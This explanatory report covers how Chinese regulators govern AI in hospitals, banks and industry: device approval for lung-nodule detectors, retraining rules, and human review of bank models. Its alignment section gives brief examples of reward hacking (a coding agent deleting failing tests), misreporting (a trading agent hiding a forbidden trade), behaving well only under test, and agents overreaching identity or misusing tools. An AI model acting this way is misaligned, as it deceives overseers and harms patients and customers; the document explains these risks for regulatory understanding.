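# How Chinese medical, financial and industrial regulators and scholars frame AI safety and accountability

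## Who regulates AI in Chinese medicine, finance and industry, and what alignment means

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the bodies that already oversee hospitals, banks and factories. The drug and device regulator oversees companies that sell software for reading CT scans. The banking supervisor oversees banks that score borrowers with machine-learning models, and the industry ministry oversees carmakers. A separate internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), governs chatbots and image generators open to the public.

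As of 4 November 2026, China had no national law devoted to AI, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business news site Caixin. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan for the year. But the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which would debate the bill, told the drafters to continue their research and set no date. The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, in an interview for 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), classes the bill as a preparatory item. Some AI rules may become law sooner, one sector at a time. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the Standing Committee in August would set up a safety regime for self-driving cars, as the *People's Daily* reporter 张 (2026) wrote in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*.

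### The regulators

Medicine has two main regulators. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves drugs and devices, including software that counts as a device. The National Health Commission (NHC) oversees hospitals and doctors, including how doctors use this software after the NMPA approves it.

Three bodies regulate finance. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) supervises banks and insurers, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission supervises brokers, fund managers and exchanges. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, oversees payments and writes technical standards for financial technology. In industry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturing and decides which vehicles may enter the market. The State Administration for Market Regulation regulates product quality and advertising across sectors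 and can order recalls of defective cars.

The CAC also works across sectors, but its main AI rules cover only generative AI. It issued these rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with six other departments. Providers must prevent their models from producing forbidden content, such as false information and incitement to subversion, and must label generated images and video. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. An application that calls a model already on file needs only to register with a local CAC office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered, according to the CAC's notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of those filings, 133 came in September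 and October.

The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves a large gap for hospitals, banks and factories. They do not cover a bank whose staff draft credit reports with a language model, or a program that classifies scans without generating content. Article 16 leaves the competent departments to write rules for their own industries, by type and grade of risk. None of the seven departments that signed the Measures is a health, drug or financial regulator.

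Several of these bodies can regulate the same product. A firm that offers patients a symptom-checking chatbot may have to file it with the CAC, and must register it with the NMPA if it meets the definition of a medical device. A hospital that adopts the chatbot answers to the NHC. The law firm Fangda Partners reports in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) that the CAC and MIIT lead joint enforcement campaigns but in practice defer to the sector's own authority on healthcare.

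### The "AI Plus" opinions

Much of the recent sector policy goes back to the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or "AI Plus" for short. It is mainly a plan to spread AI, and sets penetration targets for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council wants AI used in assisted diagnosis and health insurance, in financial services, and at every stage of industrial production. It calls for a separate policy for each sector and assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Only the last of the document's fourteen numbered points is mainly about the dangers of AI systems themselves.

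Ministries then write their own versions. MIIT issued one for factories with the CAC and six other bodies, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which cites AI Plus in its opening lines as the policy it carries out. The NFRA issued guiding opinions for banks and insurers in June 2026.

### Which texts bind

Whether a hospital or a bank can be punished for ignoring such a text depends on the text's rank. Three statutes contain most of the relevant rules. The *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), ranks laws above administrative regulations, and administrative regulations above ministry rules. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which of these can establish fines. The Standing Committee's *Standardization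 Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017) governs technical standards.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What stands behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any penalty, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any penalty except detention, within the range that a law allows |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or similar body | Penalties within the range that higher texts allow; where there are none, only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
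| "Opinions", notices, guidelines | State Council, ministries | No penalty of their own |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on making, selling or importing products that fall short, plus penalties under product-quality and consumer law |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | Nothing, unless a firm has declared that it follows the standard |
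| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | The national standards authority | Nothing; it is advice |
| Guiding case | Supreme People's Court | Courts must refer to it in similar cases |

Departmental rules have limited legal force. A ministry may use them only to carry out what a law or a State Council text already provides, and without such a basis it may not add to anyone's obligations. The Interim Measures, for example, add no fines of their own. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, counts them as the country's first departmental rules on generative AI. Under Article 21, the regulator imposes penalties according to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. If those statutes do not cover a violation, the regulator can warn, criticise or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Departmental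 rules also rank equally with one another, so a CAC rule does not override an NMPA rule. If the two conflict, the State Council decides.

On paper, "opinions" are weaker still, because no authority can fine a company for breaching an opinion alone, but they are not optional. The trade site OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* calls them "directive roadmaps" with which everyone down to individual firms must comply. The article is openly hostile to the Chinese government and probably overstates the case for private firms, but it is right about officials. The State Council addressed AI Plus to every provincial government and ministry, all of which are its subordinates. For a bank, the practical risk is that its supervisor uses the opinions to decide what to inspect, and then finds conduct that a law or rule also forbids.

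A recommended standard can gain legal force indirectly. Firms must announce which standards they follow, and a firm is liable in civil law if its product falls short of a standard it has announced. Fangda adds that courts typically check a medical AI system against both recommended and mandatory standards when deciding whether it is defective.

Court decisions have an uncertain rank. The Supreme People's Court selects some judgments as guiding cases, and provisions it issued in 2010 require lower courts to "refer to and follow" them, in the translation by Conventus Law (2020). This requirement does not apply to a guiding case that conflicts with a later law or judicial interpretation, according to Reed Smith's *Discussion of the New SPC Guidance and its practical implications* (2020). Other judgments are not binding, but judges may consider them. No official text explains what happens if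 a court ignores a guiding case. Cao (2026), in *The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System*, describes widespread confusion in the courts over which kinds of case outrank which. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classes the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions on AI disputes as judicial policy, which creates no new law but strongly influences the judges who apply existing law.

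### The Chinese vocabulary

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack), so an English translator has to choose between them, and the choice can change how readers understand a text's requirements. In the Chinese original of AI Plus, 国务院 (2025), point 14 is headed 提升安全能力水平, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates as "Boost security capability levels". A hospital that followed that heading might only harden its servers and lock down its patient data. But the risks listed under the heading are black-box models, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, which can all occur without an attacker. If the heading used "safety" instead, the hospital would have to check how often its model invents a drug dose. Neither word is quite right, because the point also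 covers data and infrastructure. The translator explains the problem in a footnote, and elsewhere in the document translates *anquan* as "safe" when it appears next to "reliable".

*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independently controllable", refers to control over supply chains. A bank satisfies it by running its model on chips and software that China can supply and control itself, regardless of how the model affects borrowers. AI Plus calls for AI that is *anquan kekong* (安全可控). Because both phrases contain *kekong*, "controllable", an English reader can easily take either as a promise that people will be able to stop the system. *Anquan*, which can mean "safe" or "secure", can also refer to supply. MIIT's manufacturing opinions use it in calling for "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies by 2027.

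*Kexin* (可信), "trustworthy", is the vaguest of the terms. AI Plus calls for applications that are "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy" but gives no test for trustworthiness. In computing, *kexin* also translates "trusted" in "trusted computing", a hardware technique for detecting whether someone has tampered with a machine's software.

Primary responsibility (主体责任, *zhuti zeren*) is the duty that a rule places on a named organisation to answer for an activity, whoever supplied the technology. Under the related principle "whoever uses it is responsible" (谁使用谁负责), the institution that deploys the system bears that duty, so a bank must answer to its regulator for software supplied by a vendor. Courts decide separately who compensates an injured patient or a cheated customer.

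### Alignment and product safety

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The Chinese word is *duiqi* (对齐), which can also mean matching entries in two sets of data. The word does not appear in the Chinese text of AI Plus. In the English version, "alignment" translates 对接, the coordination of rules and standards between countries.

Western researchers have named several ways alignment can fail. A *misspecified goal* is a target that differs from what the designers want. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might train a model to predict their future bills, and the model will then overlook sick people who cannot afford treatment. *Reward hacking* happens when a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent rewarded when all tests pass may delete the tests that fail. *Deceptive behaviour*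 happens when a system misleads people about what it is doing or would do. Examples include a trading agent that makes a forbidden trade and leaves it out of its report to the manager, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Other terms describe what researchers want instead. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly, such as a second model that shows a reviewer the suspicious lines in a huge program. *Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible factory controller stops on command even if it then misses its production target. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations, such as finding which parts of a network respond to the edge of a tumour and which to a hospital's stamp on the scan. It differs from explainability,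 which is how far the reasons for an output can be put in a form that a person can check. A bank may give a customer usable reasons for a refusal even though nobody understands the network. *Dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do serious harm if it or its user tried, for example by breaking into a power company's network, but not whether the model is inclined to do so.

Ordinary product safety is a simpler matter of whether a product hurts people in its intended use. Regulators mostly rely on validation, meaning tests which show that a system performs as required on data or in conditions like those it will meet. If a program misses tumours because the hospital has bought a new scanner, that is a product-safety failure, whatever the program's objective. By contrast, an agent that marks free beds as occupied because this improves its waiting-time score is misaligned,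 even if all its code works as written.

The two fields overlap a good deal. A misspecified goal often causes poor performance, which validation can catch. They differ on deception, because validation assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing and in use, and that assumption fails if the system can tell the two apart. Alignment also does not guarantee a safe product. For example, a chatbot that does what a fraudster wants is aligned with its user but unsafe.

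### What rules, rulings, articles and records can show

A rule is evidence of what a regulator demands but not of whether anyone complies, and there may be no penalty for ignoring an opinion or a recommended standard. A court ruling establishes who had to pay in one dispute, based only on the evidence the parties brought, and another court may not follow it. A scholar's article is evidence only of its author's views, even when the author advises the government.

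Records of approvals and accidents come closest to showing what happens in practice, but it is easy to read too much into them. The CAC's 1,245 filings prove that providers completed a procedure, but don't show how the services behave afterwards. Missing records are even harder to interpret. Fangda knew of penalties for unregistered medical AI software and for leaks of health data, but found no public warning or recall specific to healthcare AI. Few products may have needed one, or the authorities may have rarely looked or not published what they found.

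## Medical rules: device approval and the doctor's decision

China's rules for medical AI mostly leave the decision to a doctor. Device makers have to give the NMPA a great deal of evidence about how well their software works, but the rules for hospitals give much less detail on how a doctor should check it.

### When software counts as a device

The NMPA's July 2021 classification guideline sets out which AI software the agency regulates. Mok (2021), in *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products*, translates the definition as standalone software that is based on medical device data and uses AI for a medical purpose. Medical device data are the images and measurements that devices produce, such as CT scans.

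The same elements appear in the registration guideline for AI devices that the NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation issued in March 2022. Zhou's *Analysis of China's Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices* says that a product that works only on other kinds of data is not an AI medical device under that guideline. So a program that marks tumours on CT scans needs approval. A language model that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's typed complaints seems to fall outside the definition, although its mistakes could do as much harm.

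China sorts medical devices into three classes, with Class III for the highest risk. For AI software, the class depends mainly on the intended use and on how mature the algorithm is, according to Cisema, a consultancy for device makers. Software that draws a doctor's attention to possible lesions belongs in Class III. The NMPA's 2023 guideline on clinical evaluation of such software, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, lists lung nodules (small spots on the lung that may be early cancers), fractures and colon polyps among its examples.

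These guidelines are not binding, and a maker may use another method if it can justify the choice with data. Registration, however, is compulsory under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *医疗器械注册与备案管理办法* (2021), a departmental rule in force since October 2021. The same rule puts the Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which wrote the guidelines, in charge of the technical review of every Class III application, so a maker that doesn't follow them has to persuade the Center that its own method is sound.

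### What the maker has to show

The Center's reviewers care most about generalisation, meaning whether an algorithm still works on patients and scanners absent from its training data. Their reasoning is clearest in an earlier document, the review points for deep-learning software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点* (2019), which describes deep learning as a black-box algorithm built on huge amounts of data and computing power. Since the reviewers cannot read the algorithm's logic, they examine what went into it and measure its output. They look for two clinical risks: missed disease, which delays treatment, and false alarms, which lead to unnecessary treatment.

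A product-specific guideline, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则*, was in circulation by October 2024 and shows how the general requirements apply to software that helps detect lung nodules on CT images.

The maker should first collect scans from hospitals in the east, west, south, north and centre of China, and must not select scans to improve its results. It reports how many it discarded and why. Doctors then label the nodules, and an arbitrator settles disagreements. The maker lists each labeller's hospital, job title, years of experience, training and workload.

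Beijing's drug regulator proposed stricter labelling rules in a 2023 draft guide for its factory inspectors, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, which draws on the 2022 registration guideline. Under the draft, nobody may combine the jobs of labeller, reviewer and arbitrator, and a person has to check any labels made by software before the maker uses them. Inspectors should also be able to trace every scan back to the people who anonymised, cleaned and labelled it. The NMPA published a recommended industry standard for such datasets in 2022 to get dataset makers to control quality at the source, according to an explanatory article, *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析*.

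Next, the maker divides the labelled scans into a training set, a tuning set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set. No scan may appear in more than one set, and the maker must check for duplicates. Under the 2019 review points, the training set should be balanced so that it includes enough examples of rare nodules, while the test set should match the mix of cases in hospitals. A maker may enlarge the training set with flipped or rotated copies of scans, but should not normally do so with the test set, because the copies would make the test look larger than it is.

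The maker also has to describe the algorithm and justify choosing it. For the lung-nodule detector, this includes the network structure, the loss function (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) and when training stopped. The maker plots performance against the number of training scans. The curve should rise and then flatten, which suggests that more scans of the same kind would barely improve performance.

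Performance tests for a nodule detector mainly measure *recall*, the share of real nodules that the software finds, and *precision*, the share of its marks that are real nodules. The Center sets no pass mark for either, and in one place the guideline specifies a score of at least "N%" without giving a number. The maker chooses its own thresholds and justifies them with clinical guidelines and published studies.

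The maker has to report detection separately for nodules of 4–5 mm, 5–8 mm, 8–10 mm and 10–30 mm, and for different nodule densities. It also considers the patient's age and sex, the scanner's manufacturer, the radiation dose and the thickness of the image slices. This breakdown is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because a detector could find 95% of all nodules and still miss half of the smallest ones, which are the hardest to see.

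A poor result in one of these groups doesn't necessarily block approval. The maker can give a reasoned explanation and restrict the product's use in the instructions. Approval therefore depends partly on accurate instructions, which protect patients only if doctors follow them.

Clinical evaluation is the last step before approval. The 2019 review points require data from a clinical trial, either of the product itself or of a product whose core algorithm is substantially equivalent. The maker can show that its software is no worse than a similar product or the best available diagnosis. If neither comparison is possible, it can compare doctors who use the software with doctors who don't. The trial hospitals should differ from those that supplied most of the training data.

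The review points include a sample trial design for software whose main benefit is speed. Doctors using the software must be faster than doctors without it, and no less accurate. The design is sensible because it measures the doctor and the software together, but a hospital can learn little from it about what happens when doctors are busier or less skilled than those in the trial.

All these methods suit software with a narrow output that reviewers can count, and they are harder to apply to large models. A program that writes a free-text assessment can leave out a symptom or recommend the wrong dose, and reviewers have no single list of correct answers to score it against, as they do with nodules. The government nonetheless wants such products. An official call for projects, *2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), invites developers to build large models and AI agents into diagnostic software,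 and large models into surgical robots and patient monitors. It requires diagnostic products to aim for performance, safety and effectiveness that "meet the requirements of clinical application". It is much less clear how the Center would measure that for a model that can answer almost any question than for a nodule detector.

### Retraining a lung-nodule detector

Approval applies to one version of the software, but AI makers often want to retrain their models. 张建楠, 李莹莹, 周佳卉 and colleagues (2022), in *人工智能独立医用软件监管研究*, listed managing algorithm changes among the main difficulties in regulating medical AI. The 2019 review points offer a fairly precise solution based on two types of update.

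An *algorithm-driven* update changes the algorithm, its structure, its software framework or its inputs and outputs. Retraining a model from scratch without the old training data is also algorithm-driven. These updates are usually major, and the maker has to apply for a change to its registration. A *data-driven* update only adds training data. It is major if the software's performance differs from the approved performance by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise it is minor, and the maker can release it under its own quality-management system. Both the lung-nodule guideline and Beijing's draft, which came later, keep these two types.

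Suppose the NMPA has approved a detector that found 900 of the 1,000 nodules in its test set, a recall of 90%. The maker then adds 20,000 new scans to the training data, retrains the same network and tests it on another 1,000 nodules.

If the new version finds 910, the update is minor, because two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much nearly half the time by chance. If it finds 940, the update is major, because chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand tests. The maker then has to apply to the NMPA even though the detector has improved. The review points state that positive effects count as well as negative ones. This makes sense because a detector may find more nodules by marking more of everything, which gives doctors many more false alarms to deal with.

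The table shows how the 2019 rule applies to this and other changes. The nodule guideline puts such detectors in the highest software safety level, so they must meet the strictest evidence requirements.

| Change to the detector | New approval needed? | Clinical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New scans added, no significant change in performance | No | The maker still evaluates the update, and past scans may suffice |
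| New scans added, performance significantly better or worse | Yes | A study of past scans may suffice |
| Old training data discarded, model retrained on the new scans | Usually | A study of past scans may suffice |
| New network structure, or different inputs or outputs | Usually | A study of past scans may suffice |
| Substantially wider intended use, such as nodules under 4 mm | Yes | In principle, a new clinical trial |

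The first of the rule's two weaknesses is that statistical significance depends on the size of the test. An improvement from 90% to 91% is not significant with 1,000 nodules in each test, but it is with 10,000. A maker with a small test set can therefore change its software more before it needs approval, which creates a bad incentive to keep test sets small. The nodule guideline limits this problem by requiring the maker to justify its sample size.

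Second, the review points don't specify whether to compare overall performance or performance for each group of patients. The retrained detector could find more large nodules and fewer small ones, with almost no change in the total. The subgroup tests would show this, but the maker runs them and uses the results to decide whether to apply. An inspector might discover a wrong decision only later, from the maker's records.

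Some models could in theory keep learning from each hospital's scans after installation. Beijing's draft would require makers to switch this function off when they deploy the software and record that they did. Under the draft, makers should also consider a way to restore the previous version if an update goes wrong. A hospital would then know which version it has and that this version does not change on its own. Performance can still fall without an update, because the hospital's patients and scanners change.

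### Who may diagnose and prescribe

The rules for medical practice began with a worry that online clinics would let software do the doctor's job. In its 2022 trial rules for online consultations, the NHC barred AI from replacing doctors or generating prescriptions. It issued these rules as a notice rather than a departmental rule, so any penalty must be based on other health law.

In February 2025, Hunan province's Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public medical insurance, banned online hospitals from using AI-generated prescriptions (Zou, 2025, *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines*, *China Daily*). A doctor must consult thoroughly with the patient or the family before prescribing. A hospital pharmacist then checks the prescription, and a pharmacist at the shop checks it again. Hospitals in the insurance scheme must connect to a provincial platform that tracks electronic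 prescriptions.

This provincial notice comes from an insurer. It probably has force because the insurer controls payment, which matters more to most hospitals than a warning would. The platform also makes part of the ban easy to enforce, because it can record which doctor issued each prescription, but it can't show where the doctor got the idea. Zou reports that staff at the People's Hospital of Hunan Province often use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for guidance on medication. A doctor who asks the model for a drug and dose, and then types in the answer, has apparently complied with the ban.

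Since then, national policy has mostly promoted wider use of AI. In October 2025 the National Health Commission (2025) and four other agencies issued implementation opinions on AI in healthcare, known as document 30, to carry out the State Council's AI Plus policy. The agencies want AI to be widely used by 2027 for diagnosis support in primary care, decision support in specialist departments and services for patients. By 2030, AI assistance should cover essentially all primary care, which in China means township health centres, village clinics and similar institutions. Hospitals of the second tier and above should generally use AI to help read images and make treatment decisions.

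The document lists 24 areas of application. Primary-care doctors would get AI that suggests diagnoses, distinguishes between similar diseases and reviews prescriptions. In radiology, AI would draft reports and suggest treatment plans, and hospitals would move from software that looks for one disease to software that looks for several diseases in one organ. Other systems would ask patients about their symptoms before an appointment, or decide where to refer them.

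In their three short paragraphs on supervision, the agencies call for graded management, with standards that depend on whom a product serves, what it does and how risky it is. They also want developers to file medical large models with the authorities, and they want a system for evaluating these models in use, with continuous monitoring of medical quality, privacy and data security. These are instructions to build a regulatory system, and the agencies do not specify which uses belong in which grade or what error rate would be too high. Like AI Plus, the opinions contain no penalties of their own.

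Document 30 plans to put AI into nearly every clinic, but no clause in it states that a doctor makes the final decision. This is a strange omission, though the agencies probably took the principle for granted, since the word "assist" (辅助) appears throughout and the 2022 rules still apply to online consultations.

In June 2026, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, proposed a draft guide to AI in healthcare that would fill the gap. Under the draft, doctors would still make the decisions and AI would only assist them. According to LexisNexis' summary, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), doctors would have to review and confirm every AI diagnosis or treatment plan, taking account of the patient's medical history and way of life. Patients should be told how far AI is involved in their care and may refuse its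 use.

A cybersecurity committee can write about clinical judgment because *anquan*, the Chinese term for its subject, means both "security" and "safety". The draft was open for comment until 24 June. The final version would still be a practice guide, which ranks below a recommended national standard, but a court or an inspector could use it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

### What the doctor has to be able to check

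The government's plan depends on doctors who catch the software's mistakes. Whether they can do so depends on the type of mistake.

When the approved nodule detector marks a blood vessel as a nodule, a trained radiologist can look at the mark and reject it in a few seconds. But the detector also misses 100 of every 1,000 nodules and leaves no mark on them. A doctor who carefully reviews every output, as TC260 proposes, could find those 100 only by also reading the rest of the scan.

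So the doctor has to read the whole scan, preferably before looking at the software's marks. This takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software. Under the nodule guideline, the maker should state when in the workflow doctors should use the product, and one example given is before the doctor's own reading. That order is efficient, but it tempts doctors to look only at the areas the software has marked.

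Doctors also need to know whether the software works for the patient in front of them, and the device rules help a good deal with this. The instructions should contain test results for different types of nodule and scan, and known limits such as poor performance on images blurred by breathing. For a black-box model, the maker must analyse which factors affect its accuracy. This is a limited form of explainability. A doctor can learn from it, for example, that the detector is unreliable for faint nodules under 5 mm, but not why it marked a particular shadow. That may be enough for image detection, since the doctor can examine the shadow directly, but not for a language model that recommends a drug. To check that recommendation, the doctor would need to see which facts about the patient the model used and which medical source supports the dose.

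The nodule guideline also contains a sample warning for groups of patients on whom the software performed badly or had little data. For these patients, a specialist should make the diagnosis from their history, symptoms and other tests, and is responsible for it. This is reasonable medical advice, but it also gives the doctor the most responsibility in the cases where the maker has the least evidence. If the warning is in a manual and not on the screen, many doctors will probably not know that they are dealing with such a case.

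The plan is most vulnerable in primary care. Document 30 would bring AI to general practitioners to improve their ability to read images and tell diseases apart, but doctors need these same skills to notice when the AI is wrong. A radiologist can overrule a nodule detector with some confidence, but a village doctor who rarely reads CT scans has little basis for doing so.

AI may still be worth using in such clinics, because a patient whose only alternative is an untrained reader may be much better off with software that misses one nodule in ten. But it is misleading to treat the village doctor as a safeguard in that case. The agencies' own plan would strengthen shared centres for reading scans within each county's network of hospitals and clinics, and build systems for referring patients to larger hospitals. A radiologist at such a centre would be a better safeguard, able to check the AI's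 work and take responsibility for the reading. The opinions list these services alongside AI assistance, but do not require clinics to use them together.

Hospitals could also test whether doctors are checking the AI's marks by comparing the share they reject with the software's false-positive rate. Under the nodule guideline, hospitals should keep the original AI output so that they can later trace a result and establish who was accountable. The software's instructions should state its false-positive rate. If about one mark in five is false, a doctor who checks properly should reject roughly a fifth of them, while a doctor who accepts 99% is probably confirming them without checking.

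## Financial rules: explainable models and human review in banks and insurers

When a Chinese bank wants to use a language model to help decide who gets a loan, its own risk committee approves the model, the bank reports it to the NFRA, and a member of staff reviews the model's recommendations. The bank does not need the regulator's approval, whereas a company that wants to sell software for finding lung nodules in China must first register it with the NMPA.

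These arrangements come from the NFRA's 32-point guiding opinions, *关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见* (2026), issued on 18 June 2026. Dong Ximiao, chief economist at the lender Merchants Union Consumer Finance, describes them as the regulator's first dedicated framework for AI in banking and insurance (Jiang, 2026, *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance*).

The NFRA addressed the opinions to banks, insurers, wealth-management firms and financial holding companies. It did not list consumer finance companies such as Dong's, which make many small loans online, so it is unclear how far the opinions apply to them.

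Under Point 27, supervisors are to correct institutions that implement the opinions badly and punish violations strictly, though any fine still needs a basis in a law or rule. The general principles include "whoever uses it is responsible" and *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"). An NFRA official quoted in Legal Daily's *32项指导意见规范金融领域人工智能健康发展* (2026) also told institutions to stop adopting AI just because it is new.

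### Earlier rules

Before 2026, Chinese financial regulators mostly dealt with AI one use at a time. In 2018 the PBOC and three other authorities issued asset-management rules with an article on robo-advice, in which software chooses a customer's investments. Firms offering robo-advice needed a licence for investment advice. They had to give their regulator the model's main parameters and asset-allocation logic, and tell customers about the algorithm's inherent flaws. To limit herding, the rules also required a firm to intervene manually and adjust or stop the service if similar algorithms made many accounts buy and sell the same assets at once and this threatened the market.

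The PBOC then wrote standards for the algorithms themselves. Its 2021 standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance covers explainability, security, accuracy and performance, so banks had a way to assess explainability five years before the NFRA attached major consequences to it. The PBOC's 2022 ethics guideline for financial technology is broader and has sections on data security, transparency and access to financial services. Both documents are only recommended industry standards.

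The securities regulator's 2024 rules on programme trading, in which software generates or places orders, mainly address a different concern, that fast trading could disrupt the market or disadvantage slower investors. Investors must report their accounts, strategies and software before they start trading this way, and high-frequency traders have extra duties. Few people need to know why an algorithm bought a particular share, whereas a customer who is refused a loan may badly want to know why.

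China was not slow by international standards. Crisanto, Prenio and colleagues noted in a 2024 paper from the Bank for International Settlements that most financial authorities had issued no separate AI regulations, perhaps because existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already covered the same themes. The international Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), only eight days before the NFRA's opinions came out.

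### How a bank approves a model

A bank's board must put a special committee in charge of AI. The committee plans how the bank will develop and use AI and writes the internal rules. It must also keep the bank's use of AI within what its risk management can handle.

The bank then lists its AI applications and grades them by risk. Bank of China alone used AI in 274 internal scenarios by mid-2025, according to The Asian Banker's *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate*. Point 15 gives five grading factors: the importance of the business, the scale of use, the effect on customers, the bank's dependence on the model, and the model's complexity. The NFRA does not fix the number of grades or explain how to weigh the factors, so two banks could grade the same chatbot differently.

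Point 16 removes some of this discretion by classifying generative AI as high-risk if an institution uses it for financial transactions, asset valuation, credit approval, underwriting, claims or risk management. Generative AI is also high-risk if it directly concerns customers' interests and affects whether a financial contract goes ahead.

The wording leaves unclear whether older kinds of AI are automatically high-risk. In the Chinese sentence, the words for "generative AI" come at the end and appear to apply to the whole list. On that reading, a conventional machine-learning model that calculates a credit score is not automatically high-risk, although the bank might still grade it that way under point 15. Dong and The Asian Banker both describe the category as covering any AI in credit approval. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but it is odd because a conventional scoring model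 may be used to decide far more loans than a language model and can be just as hard to explain.

An institution's risk management committee must approve every high-risk application before anyone uses it. The opinions do not specify what evidence the committee should see. Point 20 requires institutions to stress-test their models and evaluate how they handle noisy data, faults and deliberately misleading inputs. Point 23 adds an assessment of the effects on particular groups of people. The opinions set no pass marks for these tests and assessments. The NMPA's reviewers set none for nodule detectors either, but they see the test results before the product goes on sale. In finance, only the institution's own staff have to approve the results before the model is used.

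Generative models from outside suppliers must also be on file with the CAC. This requirement closes part of the gap that the Interim Measures leave for models used only by a bank's own staff. But a CAC filing mostly concerns forbidden content, so it is weak evidence that a model can assess borrowers.

Under point 29, institutions must report to the NFRA or its local office if they use generative AI in public-facing services or high-risk applications. The NFRA sets no deadline and does not require institutions to wait for an answer. The reports will probably be most useful for deciding which banks to inspect. The NFRA may issue more detailed standards later, because in point 28 it promises a technical framework for generative AI in the sector.

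Once a high-risk application is running, the bank has to monitor it and have people who can intervene at the key steps. Point 17 also requires the bank to set conditions for shutting the model down in an emergency and for retiring it, and to have either a backup system or a manual process to replace it.

The manual process may be the hardest part to maintain, because it needs staff who can still do the work. If a model handles 5,000 loan applications a day and the bank has let most of its credit officers go, the bank cannot quickly return to manual decisions. An emergency shutdown would then stop lending, so managers would be reluctant to order one.

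### The black box and the final decision

The NFRA objects to black-box models partly because they can make it hard to hold anyone responsible in key business processes (point 14). For example, a vendor might supply a model, the bank's data team might adjust it and a branch might act on its output. If nobody can tell why the model went wrong, each can blame the others.

The main response is in Point 22, which requires banks to include a human review step whenever an AI model contributes to a key decision that affects customers' rights or has a substantial financial effect. If the application is high-risk and the technology is not explainable enough, the AI may serve only as an aid, and a person must make the final decision.

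The NFRA has not banned automated decisions. If a model is explainable enough, it can apparently make a high-risk decision as long as someone reviews it. The Asian Banker therefore slightly overstates the opinions when it takes them to mean that AI should support human judgment and not replace it.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "explainable enough", which is largely up to the bank. Under Point 21, institutions are to set their own standards of transparency and explainability for high-risk uses, and to explain the logic of the model's design, data, feature selection and output. A bank has a reason to set a low standard, because a model that meets it needs fewer staff.

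Language models make the problem worse. A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for income, existing debts and missed payments, and anyone can add them up. Nobody can check a language model's answer that way. The model will write a fluent explanation on request, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with what produced the answer. For example, it might mark an applicant down for living in a poor district but cite unstable income.

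A bank that accepted such a paragraph as an explanation would place the fewest restrictions on a model that nobody understands. It could better test the explanation by changing the applicant's file and running the model again. If the stated reason for a refusal is two missed payments, deleting them should change the recommendation, but changing the applicant's address should not. This test takes little work, and the bank can run it on thousands of old files before the risk committee decides. The opinions leave the choice of method to the bank, so it is free to use this test.

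### Threats from AI agents

The opinions also cover AI agents, such as one that pays insurance claims. The NFRA wants institutions to explore agents cautiously. Point 25 lists the dangers: data leaks, contaminated memory, identity overreach (身份越权), tool misuse and running out of control (运行失控).

The terms are not defined, but most are fairly easy to interpret. A claims agent with contaminated memory might treat a false note from one conversation as a fact about the next customer. Identity overreach would include using a manager's login to approve a claim above the agent's own limit. Tool misuse would include using a refund tool to transfer money for other purposes.

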